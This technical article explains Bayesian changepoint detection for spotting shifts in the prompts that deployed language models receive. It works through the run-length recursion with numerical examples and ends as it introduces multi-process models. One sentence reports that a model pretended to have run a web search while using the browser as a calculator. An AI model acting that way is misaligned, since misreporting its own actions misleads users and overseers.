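# Bayesian Changepoint Detection for Shifts in the Inputs of Deployed Language Models

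## What is monitored, and what counts as a change

Changepoint detection is a branch of statistics that looks for when a stream of data begins to follow a different probability distribution. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou et al., 2021) lists many uses, including industrial quality control, seismology and epidemic tracking. Bayesian versions assign a probability to each explanation of the data (nothing has changed, something changed an hour ago, something changed last week) and update those probabilities as each observation arrives.

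Large language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt, are a newer application of changepoint detection. A developer tests a model on one collection of prompts and then releases it to people who send whatever they like. The mix of prompts in the tests is the *evaluation distribution*. The *input distribution* is the set of probabilities with which different kinds of prompt reach the model in a given period, and it changes over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the seasons as reasons. These changes are a problem for a detector because ordinary traffic may have no stable mix to compare against.

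### An evaluation score is an average

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, write down the dependence of a score on its prompts for code-writing tests. In simplified form:

expected score = Σ P(t) × s(t), summed over all prompts t

P(t) is the probability of prompt t, and s(t) is the average score of the model's answers to it. If the model and the scoring rule stay the same, the overall average score can change only if P(t) changes.

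Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of casual chats and on 2% of agentic coding tasks, in which it runs tools and edits files over many steps. The overall failure rate then depends on the mix:

- 90% chat, 10% coding: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%
- 60% chat, 40% coding: 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%

Failures nearly triple, from 290 to 860 per 100,000 requests, although the model is unchanged. Weighting every task equally, as many benchmarks do, would give a failure rate of 1.05% (1,050 per 100,000), which matches neither period. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this practice with weighting by usage.

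The numbers are invented, but the example uses agentic work because Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that chats from 2023–24 were a much poorer guide to current failure rates in the categories closest to agentic work. For simplicity, the example holds the rate within each category constant. The prompts inside "agentic coding" could also change, say from one-file fixes to the migration of whole codebases, and the 2% rate would probably change with them. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the simpler case, in which the components of the mixture stay the same and their weights change, as "sub-population shift".

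Failures are what matter, but one reason to monitor inputs instead is that failures are rare and expensive to grade, while prompts are plentiful and need no grading. For example, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search in 35 of every 100,000 turns. Detecting a doubling of that rate directly would require a great many graded conversations.

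### Inputs, model and right answers

A deployed system can change in at least three places, and a monitor of prompts covers one of them.

The inputs can change while the right answer to each input stays the same, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. The right answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of tax law: after a reform, the same taxpayer with the same records may no longer count as compliant. A language model that answers tax questions would start to give wrong answers, and no statistic computed from the prompts would show the change unless users began to ask differently.

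The model itself can also change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial model endpoints for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes, none of which a provider confirmed. Users' behavior cannot explain these changes because the prompt never varied. Williams and colleagues instead held the model fixed. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and from an earlier model's, so that a difference in misbehavior rates between the two sets reflected the conversations alone.

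Outside such experiments, the separation is less clear. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats each prompt as possibly dependent on everything before it, including the model's own replies. If an update makes a model's replies shorter, users may send more follow-up questions, which shifts the input distribution even though the users and their needs are the same.

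### From a prompt to a number

Detectors work on a *monitoring statistic*, a number or vector computed from each prompt or batch of prompts, rather than on raw text. No detector can find a change that doesn't affect this statistic. Four kinds of statistic are common.

A *classifier score* comes from a second model that rates each prompt for some property, such as toxicity, or sorts it by task. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort requests from more than 200 applications at the company T-Tech, and the model matched the human consensus in 90.6% to 99.6% of cases. Such a score reflects only the property being rated. A toxicity score is close to zero for both casual chat and agentic coding, so the move from 90/10 to 60/40 would barely change it.

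*Topic counts* record how many prompts in a batch fall under each heading. At T-Tech, classification and information extraction made up about 63% of traffic, and requests with tools attached about 12%. A topic count is the right statistic for the 90/10 example. But someone has to choose the headings in advance, so a new kind of request ends up under "other" or the wrong heading, and a change within a heading doesn't affect the count. Each observation also requires a batch of prompts, which may take an hour or a day to collect.

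An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Nobody has to name the topics first. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, turn embeddings into a single drift value in three steps:

1. Divide a baseline sample into clusters of similar texts and record the share of texts in each.
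2. Assign every new text to the nearest of those clusters.
3. Compare the new shares with the old ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical.

In their tests, adding clusters increased sensitivity, but only up to somewhere between six and ten clusters. The method can miss changes because step 2 assigns an unfamiliar topic to the nearest existing cluster instead of creating a new one, and any change that preserves the cluster shares produces a drift value of zero. The value also doesn't identify the cause of a change. When Gupta and colleagues monitored the search queries of an online design platform, drift jumped in the fifth week and stayed high because the data pipeline had changed how it handled gibberish and non-English queries.

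*Perplexity* measures how predictable a text is to a reference language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Garbled input, rare languages and machine-generated strings tend to raise it. But perplexity does not identify the subject of a text, so half the traffic could switch from recipes to medical questions without changing the average if the two topics were equally predictable.

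### Changepoints, short-lived anomalies and drift

A *changepoint* is a time at which the distribution of the monitoring statistic changes and stays changed. Say a company connects its model to a popular code editor on a Tuesday, and coding rises from 10% of prompts to 40% and stays there.

A *short-lived anomaly* is a brief run of unusual inputs after which the earlier distribution returns. For example, a riddle might go viral and thousands of people might paste it into the chat window for an afternoon, with traffic back to normal by the next morning. Statisticians also call this a "collective anomaly". *anomaly* (2020), a paper on a suite of detection methods, defines the term as a segment of data that is unusual compared with the structure of the whole. *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data* (2020) treats an anomaly as a pair of changepoints, one away from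 a common baseline and one back to it.

*Drift* is gradual change with no single time of onset. Coding rises by half a percentage point a week and takes more than a year to get from 10% to 40%. (Usage varies here. Webb and colleagues apply "concept drift" to any difference between the distributions at two times, sudden or slow.)

On the afternoon of the riddle, the data cannot show whether the new traffic will last. The model in *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) reflects this by using the same marker for a changepoint and the start of an anomaly, and a different marker only when the data revert. The analyst must also set a maximum length for an anomaly. A two-week school holiday is an anomaly if the limit is three weeks, but two changepoints if the limit is one week. Webb and colleagues likewise make the longest permissible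 "blip" a parameter. The boundary between an anomaly and a changepoint is therefore partly a convention, and a value that suits a homework helper may not suit a coding tool.

### False alarms and delay

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. *Detection delay* is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. In a small demonstration, Xie and colleagues draw random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then raise the mean to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see on a plot. A standard detector with a threshold of 2 raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have shortened the delay, but it causes a false alarm at observation 112.

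The usual measure of false alarms is the *average run length to false alarm*, the expected number of observations before an alarm if no change ever occurs. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. Interpreting it requires knowing the volume of traffic. Tsymboi and colleagues report 116 million requests a month to their model. A detector that processed each request separately, with an average run length of one million, would produce about 116 false alarms a month, or nearly four a day. A detector that processed one topic count per hour, with an average run length of 720, would produce roughly one a month, but could react no faster than once an hour.

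### Bayes' rule and the two base rates

Bayes' rule states how far evidence should shift the balance between two hypotheses. In odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are P(change) / P(no change) before the data. The likelihood ratio is P(data | change) / P(data | no change). The *predictive probability* of an observation is its probability under a hypothesis, calculated before the observation arrives. For each new prompt, the likelihood ratio is the predictive probability under "change" divided by the predictive probability under "no change". The denominator comes from a *background model*, which is a probability model of normal traffic. The *posterior weight* of a hypothesis is its probability given all the data so far.

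In the earlier coding example, coding makes up 10% of prompts under the background model and 40% under the alternative. Each coding prompt therefore multiplies the odds of a change by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each chat prompt multiplies them by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. If 8 of the next 20 prompts are coding, the likelihood ratio is 4⁸ × (2/3)¹², about 505, which raises a prior probability of one in a thousand to a posterior of about 34%. After 30 prompts, 12 of them coding, the posterior is 92%. This calculation treats prompts as independent, so it overstates the evidence when it counts forty coding turns from one user in one session as forty separate observations.

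"Base rate" has two meanings in this setting, and they enter the formula in different places.

The *change rate* is how often changes or anomalies occur, and it sets the prior odds. If changes were a hundred times rarer, at one in 100,000, the probability of a change after the same 30 prompts would be only about 10%.

The *traffic mix* is the share of each kind of prompt in normal traffic, and it sets the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose coding makes up 25% of prompts on an ordinary weekday, but the background model still uses 10%. A hundred ordinary prompts, 25 of them coding, then multiply the odds of a change by about 70, and the next hundred do so again. In this simple setting, the error from a wrong traffic mix grows as more prompts arrive, whereas a wrong change rate alters the odds by one fixed factor, which more data can outweigh.

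### Changed since launch, or different from the tests?

To calibrate a detector, an operator needs a *reference sample*, a fixed set of inputs that represents normal traffic. The sample could be prompts from the first weeks after release, in which case an alarm means that traffic has changed since launch. It could also be the evaluation prompts, in which case an alarm means that traffic differs from what the developer tested.

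The answers can differ in either direction. Suppose the developer tested on the 60/40 mix and published a failure rate of 0.86%, but launch traffic was 90/10. As long as traffic stays at 90/10, a comparison with launch shows no change, even though the published rate is almost three times too high. If traffic later moves to 60/40, the comparison with launch correctly raises an alarm, just as the published rate becomes accurate. A mismatch on the first day of deployment is realistic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that prompts in two public safety benchmarks are more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary chat.

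A benchmark drawn from real traffic may differ from that traffic on purpose. Tsymboi and colleagues sampled theirs from about 100,000 monthly queries, many of them near-copies generated from templates. A uniform random sample would have matched the traffic almost perfectly, but most of it would have been near-duplicates. They instead sampled each template in proportion to the square root of its frequency, so a template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places as one with 100, rather than a hundred times as many. The resulting benchmark stayed close to production in its mix of tasks but differed more in its mix of applications. If it were used as the reference sample, a detector that counted requests per application would find this deliberate mismatch on the first day.

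## How Bayesian changepoint detection updates its beliefs with each prompt

The coding example compared two known mixes, 10% coding before the change and 40% after it. In practice, an operator rarely knows the second number in advance and doesn't know when the change will come. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that handles both unknowns together. It keeps a separate model of the traffic for every possible time of the last change and reweights those models as each prompt arrives. *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems* (Fearnhead and Liu, 2007) describes a closely related algorithm.

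### Run length and hazard

The *run length* is the number of observations since the last changepoint. If the last change came just before the 21st prompt, the run length after the 23rd prompt is 3. With each new prompt, the run length can grow by one or drop to zero. In Adams and MacKay's version, a run length of zero means that the change falls right after the latest prompt, so the next prompt starts a new run.

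The *hazard* is the prior probability that a change occurs at the next observation. It may depend on how old the run is:

H(g) = P(gap = g) / P(gap ≥ g)

If the number of observations between one changepoint and the next follows a geometric distribution with mean λ, the hazard is 1/λ at every age. Adams and MacKay used this constant hazard in all three of their demonstrations. They set λ to 250 for measurements from a drilled well and for daily stock returns, and to 1,000 for weekly records of coal-mine disasters.

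The hazard applies to each observation, so it has to be set according to the volume of traffic. A hazard of 1/1,000 would imply 116,000 changes a month for a detector that processes each of T-Tech's 116 million monthly requests separately.

### The recursion

The method rests on two assumptions:

- Whether a change occurs depends only on the current run length.
- Prompts within a run are independent draws from one distribution, and the parameters of each new run are unrelated to those of the old one.

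The second assumption means that only the prompts in the current run help to predict the next one. Write rₜ for the run length after prompt t and xₜ for the monitoring statistic of that prompt. The joint probability of the run length and all the data so far is a sum over the previous run lengths:

P(rₜ, x₁…xₜ) = Σ P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | rₜ₋₁, data in that run) × P(rₜ₋₁, x₁…xₜ₋₁)

The first factor comes from the hazard. The second, π(r), is the predictive probability of the new prompt given a particular run length. The third is the result of the same calculation for the previous prompt, so the formula is recursive.

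The run length has only two possible next values, so the sum splits into two branches. J(r) is the joint probability before the new prompt, and J′(r) is the joint probability after it.

- Growth branch: J′(r + 1) = J(r) × π(r) × (1 − H(r + 1))
- Changepoint branch: J′(0) = Σ J(r) × π(r) × H(r + 1), summed over all r

Most of each old run length's probability moves to the next run length up, and a small part moves to a run length of zero. Dividing each J′ by the sum of all the J′ values gives the posterior weights. This step is called *normalisation*, and the sum is the probability of all the data under the whole model.

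As an algorithm:

1. Put all the weight on run length zero, with prior parameters. (If monitoring joins a stream that is already under way, spread the weight over the run lengths it might have reached.)
2. When a prompt arrives, calculate its predictive probability under every run length.
3. Calculate the growth branch for each run length.
4. Calculate the changepoint branch.
5. Divide by the total to get the posterior weights, and use these in place of J at the next step.
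6. Add the new prompt to the parameters of each surviving run, and give run length zero the prior parameters.
7. Return to step 2.

### Updates for counts and scores

Step 6 is cheap if the prior is *conjugate*, which means that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior and only its parameters change. A few stored numbers then summarise an entire run. The standard updates for three kinds of count are:

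| Monitoring statistic | Stored for each run | After observing x | Predictive probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic present (x = 1) or absent (x = 0) | a, b | a + x, b + 1 − x | a / (a + b) for x = 1 |
| One of K topics | a₁ … a_K | add 1 to the entry for that topic | that topic's entry / sum of all entries |
| Number of topic prompts in an hour | a, b | a + x, b + 1 | negative binomial with mean a / b |

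The priors are beta, Dirichlet and gamma distributions. Adams and MacKay used the gamma prior, with a = b = 1, for the coal-mine disaster data.

For a Gaussian score whose mean and variance are both unknown, each run stores four numbers: a mean m, the number κ of observations that this mean is worth, and two numbers α and β that describe the variance. An observation x changes them as follows:

- m becomes (κm + x) / (κ + 1)
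- κ becomes κ + 1
- α becomes α + 1/2
- β becomes β + κ(x − m)² / (2(κ + 1)), using the old m and κ

The predictive distribution is a Student's t with 2α degrees of freedom, center m and squared scale β(κ + 1) / (ακ). It is usually wide when the run is short and narrows as data accumulate.

A new run's prediction is wide enough to fit almost any traffic, so it gives little probability to any particular observation. This keeps a new run from becoming the most probable explanation at every prompt. A long run makes a sharper prediction and gains weight each time that prediction is roughly right.

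Many classifier scores do not follow the assumed Gaussian distribution. Toxicity scores, for example, cluster near zero. Averaging scores over batches or taking their logarithms brings them closer to Gaussian, but averaging slows detection somewhat.

### Twenty prompts without a topic, then three with it

Suppose an operator records whether each prompt concerns a given topic. The first twenty prompts do not, and the next three do. The prior on the topic's share of prompts is uniform, so a = b = 1.

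Under "no change", the run already contains 20 prompts without the topic, which makes a = 1 and b = 21. The probability of the three topic prompts is

1/22 × 2/23 × 3/24 = 6/12,144

The numerators rise because each topic prompt adds one to a. Under "change at the first of them", the counts start again at a = b = 1:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

The ratio of the two likelihoods is 506. With a hazard of 1/100, the prior odds of a change are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are about 5 to 1. With a hazard of 1/1,000, the posterior odds are about 1 to 2, so "no change" is still more likely. A fourth topic prompt would multiply the odds by 5 and make a change more likely than not at either hazard.

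These odds compare only two hypotheses, but the change might have come a prompt or two later, or earlier if the first few prompts of the new run happened to miss the topic. If a single change could fall anywhere after the first prompt, the probability of no change is about 12% with the higher hazard and 58% with the lower one. With the higher hazard, the probability that the new run started at the first topic prompt is 61%, and the probability that it started one prompt earlier is 13%.

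A much smaller hazard requires only a little more evidence. At T-Tech's volume, one expected change a month means a hazard of about 1 in 116 million per prompt. After the same 20 prompts, 14 topic prompts in a row would outweigh that low hazard.

The prior on the topic's share can matter just as much. A uniform prior has a mean share of 50%, which is unrealistic for most topics. A prior with a = 1 and b = 9 has a mean of 10% and lowers the ratio from 506 to about 23. With a hazard of 1/100, the odds would then be more than 4 to 1 against a change.

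A longer history without the topic also raises the ratio. If 200 prompts without the topic had come first instead of 20, the three topic prompts would give a ratio of about 349,000 under the uniform prior. A ratio that large is reasonable if three unrelated people sent the prompts, but not if one person sent all three in one session.

### Why run length zero is useless as an alarm

The next table shows the recursion for the three topic prompts, using a hazard of 1/100. It leaves out changes within the first twenty prompts for brevity.

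| Hypothesis | Before the three | After the 1st | After the 2nd | After the 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.0% | 89.1% | 51.7% | 15.2% |
| Change just before the 1st | 1.0% | 9.9% | 44.0% | 77.5% |
| Change just before the 2nd | | 1.0% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Change just before the 3rd | | | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Change just after the 3rd | | | | 1.0% |

The lowest entry in each column is the posterior weight of run length zero. It is 1.0% every time, which is exactly the hazard. Nothing in the data can move it, as the two branches show when H is constant:

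- Changepoint branch: H × Σ J(r) × π(r)
- All growth branches together: (1 − H) × Σ J(r) × π(r)
- Total: Σ J(r) × π(r)

Dividing the first line by the third leaves H because both branches contain the same predictive probabilities, which cancel. Run length zero means a change *after* the latest prompt, and that prompt carries no information about what happens after it.

When the hazard is constant, the posterior probability of run length zero always equals the hazard, whatever the data. This is easy to miss, and *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) describes that posterior as the probability of a changepoint at the current time. An operator who followed that description, with a hazard of 1/100 and an alarm threshold of 50%, would never get an alarm. Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*,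 reported the identity during an audit and confirmed it with a jump of six standard deviations, which left the probability of run length zero at the hazard of 0.001.

The problem comes from where the recursion places the new observation. Fearnhead and Liu use the fresh prior to calculate the latest observation's probability under the newest hypothesis, so that hypothesis's weight responds to the data. It corresponds to run length one in Adams and MacKay's numbering. With a constant hazard, the two versions agree on the relative weights of all run lengths from one upward. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, use "run length zero" for the hypothesis that applies the fresh prior to the current observation, so the label alone doesn't show which version a program uses. If the probability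 of run length zero stays fixed at the hazard, the program uses Adams and MacKay's version.

Two alarm rules avoid this problem. One adds up the weights of short run lengths, such as one to five. In the table, this sum rises from 47% after the second topic prompt to 84% after the third. *BLAST* (2025), a method for streams of images, also treats weight concentrated at small run lengths as the sign of a recent change. The other rule tracks the most probable run length and raises an alarm when it drops sharply, as it does here from 22 to 3. *Online data-driven changepoint detection for high-dimensional dynamical systems* (Lin, Mengaldo and Maulik, 2023) lists this rule along with one that tracks the most probable set of changepoints.

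Summing the probabilities of short run lengths helps when the evidence for a change is strong but its exact time is unclear, because the probability is then spread across neighboring run lengths. The sum needs a warm-up period, though, because every run is short when monitoring begins. An 84% posterior also does not guarantee a particular false alarm rate or detection delay, because its accuracy depends on the prior and the background model.

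### Cost and pruning

The exact recursion adds one possible run length per prompt, so the millionth prompt requires a million predictive probabilities. The total number computed grows with the square of the stream's length, and a month of prompts at T-Tech's volume would require about 7 × 10¹⁵.

Almost all of those run lengths have negligible probability, so practical versions delete some. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the tail of the distribution when its total probability falls below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴. The average computation per observation is then roughly proportional to the expected run length, although in the worst case it still grows with the number of observations. Duran-Martin and colleagues describe a simpler rule that keeps the K most probable run lengths and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

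Evidence for a change often builds up slowly, and Fearnhead and Liu point out that later data cannot restore a hypothesis the algorithm has already dropped. They keep every hypothesis whose weight is above a threshold and choose randomly among the rest. Each lighter hypothesis is kept with a probability equal to its weight divided by the threshold. If it is kept, they raise its weight to the threshold, which leaves its expected weight unchanged. They also spread the randomly kept hypotheses along the stream, so one close to the true time of the change should remain even if the exact one is dropped. When they used this method to divide 35 million bases of human chromosome 1 into regions, it kept an average of 117 hypotheses instead of more than 3,500 and took six seconds on a desktop computer.

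When changes are rare, pruning can delete a new changepoint hypothesis before a second prompt can support it. Under the identity above, a new hypothesis starts with a weight equal to the hazard. If the hazard is 1 in 116 million, a rule that deletes every run length with a weight below 10⁻⁴ will delete every new hypothesis. The threshold has to be well below the hazard, or the program has to exempt new hypotheses from pruning for a while.

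A fixed cap on the run length is also risky, because in stable traffic the longest run usually has most of the probability. Deleting that run because of its age and rescaling the rest can make short runs look probable when nothing has changed, and it also breaks the run-length-zero identity. Pooling the oldest runs avoids this.

### Why embeddings strain the method

The updates above involve one score or a handful of counts, but an embedding may have thousands of components. *CHASM* (2026), for example, applies online changepoint detection to 2,560-dimensional token embeddings of Wikipedia articles. With 2,560 dimensions, a Gaussian model that allows every pair of components to be correlated needs a covariance matrix with about 3.3 million distinct entries. Each run length needs its own matrix, so a detector that keeps 100 run lengths would update about 330 million numbers per observation.

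Estimating 3.3 million covariances also poses a statistical problem that more computing power would not solve. Twenty prompts are too few to determine them, so the predictive probability under a short run depends almost entirely on the prior, and short runs are the ones that matter for detecting a recent change.

The usual remedy is to compress the data first. Lin and colleagues, working on simulated fluid flow, trained a neural network to reduce each snapshot to a few components that are as independent as possible. They could then run the one-dimensional Gaussian update on each component and multiply the predictive probabilities. Independence matters because multiplying treats each component as separate evidence. If 64 components each favor a change by a factor of only 1.1, the product favors it by about 450, but if the components are copies of one another, the correct factor is still 1.1.

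A cruder way to compress prompts is to assign each embedding to one of perhaps ten clusters and use the K-topics update. This keeps the exact recursion but misses shifts that don't change the proportion of prompts in each cluster.

### Extensions to neural models

The recursion uses a predictive probability averaged over every plausible setting of the traffic model's parameters. Conjugate models give this average in closed form, but it is intractable for a neural network with millions of parameters.

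Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020), in *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, avoid the average altogether. Their method has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals while the live network goes on learning.
2. Use a checkpoint from 100 batches ago to score every batch that has arrived since, for instance by how improbable it finds the data.
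3. For each possible split of those 100 scores, compare one Gaussian for the whole window with separate Gaussians before and after the split.
4. Declare a change if the best split improves the fit by more than a threshold.

The checkpoint has not been trained on the batches it scores, so its scores stay comparable across the window. The live network would adapt to new data and blur the change. The method sets a limit δ on the total probability of a false alarm between two real changes, instead of using a prior on when changes occur. Each test uses part of δ, and each part is 1% smaller than the one before. The bound holds only if the scores are independent and Gaussian.

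The method detects changes with a delay. With the published settings, it tests every 50 batches and ignores splits within 25 batches of either end of the window, so a change first becomes a candidate between 25 and 75 batches after it happens. The shrinking allowance also raises the threshold during a long quiet period. After 1,000 tests without an alarm, the allowance for the next test is less than a ten-thousandth of the first.

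Titsias and colleagues compared their method with a Bayesian detector that ran on the network's one-step prediction scores, with a hazard of 1/500. They measured the number of correctly detected changes divided by the number of all true or detected changes, so a perfect result is 1. In their hardest test, each change replaced one of five classes of image. With batches of 20 images the checkpoint method scored 0.80, against 0.43 for the best Bayesian setting. With batches of 100 the scores were 0.98 and 0.96. Larger batches therefore removed most of the difference. (They describe the Bayesian alarm as the probability that the run length returns to zero, with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.6. In the original recursion that probability would have stayed at 0.002, so the detector must have used a version that responds to data.)

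This approach is simpler to use with deployed language models because their weights are usually fixed. A fixed reference model that computes each prompt's perplexity already acts as a checkpoint, though it still misses shifts between equally predictable topics.

*Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning* (Li, Boyd and colleagues, 2021) keeps the Bayesian treatment but drops the assumption that each run is independent of the last. For each batch, a binary variable records whether a change has occurred. The old posterior becomes the new prior in either case, but if there was a change, the method first divides its variance by a number β between 0 and 1. The model therefore keeps its best estimate but becomes less certain of it. The method calculates the probability of a change with the usual odds formula, approximating the predictive probability where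 it can't be computed exactly.

This softening suits traffic in which one topic grows and the rest stay the same, because a full reset would discard everything learned about the other topics. But it also weakens the evidence for an abrupt change. In the 20-plus-3 example, the β of 2/3 that Li and colleagues used for image classification lowers the ratio from 506 to 2.8, because the topic is still rare under the "changed" model. A smaller β restores much of the contrast.

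There are two possibilities for each batch, so the number of possible histories doubles each time. Li and colleagues therefore use a *beam search*, which keeps only the K most probable histories, so the computation per batch doesn't grow with the length of the stream. A history that looks improbable at first can later become the most probable. Because the most probable histories tend to be nearly identical, the search also reserves places for less probable branches, which gives some protection against the pruning problem described above.

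In a test that predicted gas concentrations from aging chemical sensors, Li and colleagues' method had an average error of 0.105, compared with 0.243 for a version of Adams and MacKay's method. But on two sets of transformed images, a simpler method that forgets at a steady rate did about as well. Li and colleagues suggest that their artificial changes were too evenly spaced for detection to help much. These results measure how well a model predicts after a shift, but a monitor has to report the shift, and a model that adapts smoothly can predict well without giving a clear signal that one occurred.

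Later work combines these ideas. Duran-Martin and colleagues show that many existing methods differ only in a few choices, such as what the hypotheses track and how much past information they discard after a change. Their new method tracks a single run length. If the probability that the run continues is above a threshold, the method blends the old estimate with the original prior in proportion to that probability. Otherwise it resets completely, so it can follow drift as well as abrupt changes. On hourly electricity demand, it was one of the two quickest of four methods to adapt after a change in March 2020, around the start of Covid restrictions.

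*ARCADE* (2025), a method for controlling robots, combines softened posteriors with a beam of the most probable changepoint histories. Repeated softening may increase uncertainty faster than new observations can reduce it, but the paper proves that the variance of the predictions stays bounded if each stable stretch contains sufficiently informative data.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can approximate the Bayesian average over possible changepoints within its own computation. The proof covers a single change between two linear relationships with Gaussian noise, which is much simpler than a stream of prompts.

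## Telling a short-lived anomaly from a lasting change

Every hypothesis in the run-length recursion describes one unbroken run that extends to the latest prompt. That run can continue or a new one can begin, but an earlier run cannot resume. When traffic returns to normal after a short-lived anomaly, the recursion can therefore only treat the return as another change.

### Why a burst counts as two changepoints

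Suppose a classifier flags prompts about one topic. It flags 20 of the first 1,000 prompts, then eight in a row while a riddle goes viral, then none of the next 20. With a hazard of 1/1,000 and a uniform prior on the flag rate, the main explanations compare as follows:

| Explanation | Prior factor | Eight flagged | Twenty unflagged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.56 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
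| One change, at the start of the burst | 10⁻³ | 1/9 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Two changes, at its start and end | 10⁻⁶ | 1/9 | 1/21 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

Two changes are about 480 times as probable as one and about 79,000 times as probable as none. The recursion therefore yields two changepoints, and almost all the posterior probability moves to a run that began when the burst ended.

That new run contains 20 prompts. The detector ignores the 1,000 prompts before the burst because Adams and MacKay treat each run as unrelated to the last. This makes the detector less sensitive. With the original 1,000 prompts as background, three flagged prompts in a row would favor a change by a factor of about 24,000. After the reset, the factor is 506, as in the earlier example with 20 prompts. A prior concentrated near 2% would reduce the loss of sensitivity, but it would make a jump to 50% harder to fit.

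The opposite policy is to stop updating the background estimate during an alarm. *On Detecting Transient Phenomena* (Bélanger, 2013) describes such a rule for astronomy, where a typical target is a brief X-ray flare. The method compares each measurement with a background estimate based on earlier ones. If the measurement's relative likelihood falls below a threshold, such as 1/8, the method raises an alarm and leaves the measurement out of the estimate, so a flare can't distort it. But if the source has brightened for good, most later measurements will also be left out, and the estimate will never adjust to the new level.

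### A background model and an anomaly model side by side

A detector can avoid both problems by permanently keeping a background model and an anomaly model and moving weight between them. Neither model overwrites the other, so the background model is still available when the burst ends.

The simplest version needs four numbers:

- The classifier flags 2% of prompts in normal traffic.
- It flags 50% of prompts during an anomaly.
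- An anomaly begins at any given prompt with probability 0.001.
- An anomaly in progress ends at any given prompt with probability 0.1, so the average one lasts ten prompts.

Write w for the posterior weight of the anomaly. Each prompt requires two steps. The *prediction* allows for the chance that an anomaly has just begun or ended:

p = 0.9 × w + 0.001 × (1 − w)

The *update* then applies Bayes' rule, using the probability of the new prompt under each model:

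new w = p × A / (p × A + (1 − p) × B)

A is the prompt's probability under the anomaly model, which is 0.5 whether or not the classifier flags it. B is the prompt's probability under the background model, which is 0.02 for a flagged prompt and 0.98 for an unflagged one.

Before any data arrive, the weight rests at the level where beginnings and endings balance, 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1), or about 0.01. Starting from there, three flagged prompts and then two unflagged ones change it as follows:

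| Prompt | Prediction p | p × A | (1 − p) × B | New weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 0.0198 | 0.20 |
| Flagged | 0.181 | 0.0904 | 0.0164 | 0.85 |
| Flagged | 0.762 | 0.381 | 0.0048 | 0.99 |
| Unflagged | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.109 | 0.80 |
| Unflagged | 0.723 | 0.362 | 0.271 | 0.57 |

Each flagged prompt multiplies the odds of an anomaly by 0.5/0.02 = 25. An unflagged prompt only about halves them (0.5/0.98 ≈ 0.51), because half the prompts in an anomaly are unflagged. The weight therefore rises faster than it falls. Three more unflagged prompts would lower it to about 0.10.

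During a long stretch of unflagged prompts, the weight falls below its resting level to about 0.001. The same three flagged prompts would then raise it to 0.04, 0.52 and 0.96, so an alarm set at 0.8 would go off one prompt later.

The example fixes the background flag rate at 2%, but a detector can also estimate it as prompts arrive. A common approximation counts each prompt toward the background in proportion to the background's weight. The three flagged prompts in the table would then add about 0.80, 0.15 and 0.01 to the count of flagged background prompts, for a total of just under one instead of three. This approximation is a gradual version of Bélanger's rule.

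The filter can hold several anomaly models, such as one for a viral riddle and one for a scripted attack. The calculation is the same, with one weight per model. The two-state version has no model of lasting change. If the flag rate rose to 50% and stayed there, the anomaly's weight would remain high most of the time, and the filter would treat the new rate as one very long anomaly.

### Multi-process forecasting models

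This way of weighing models against each other is much older than the run-length recursion. P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens published a forecasting method based on it in 1971 and explained its foundations more fully in 1976. They designed their *multi-process model* for series, such as economic data, that contain stray values as well as gradual and abrupt changes.

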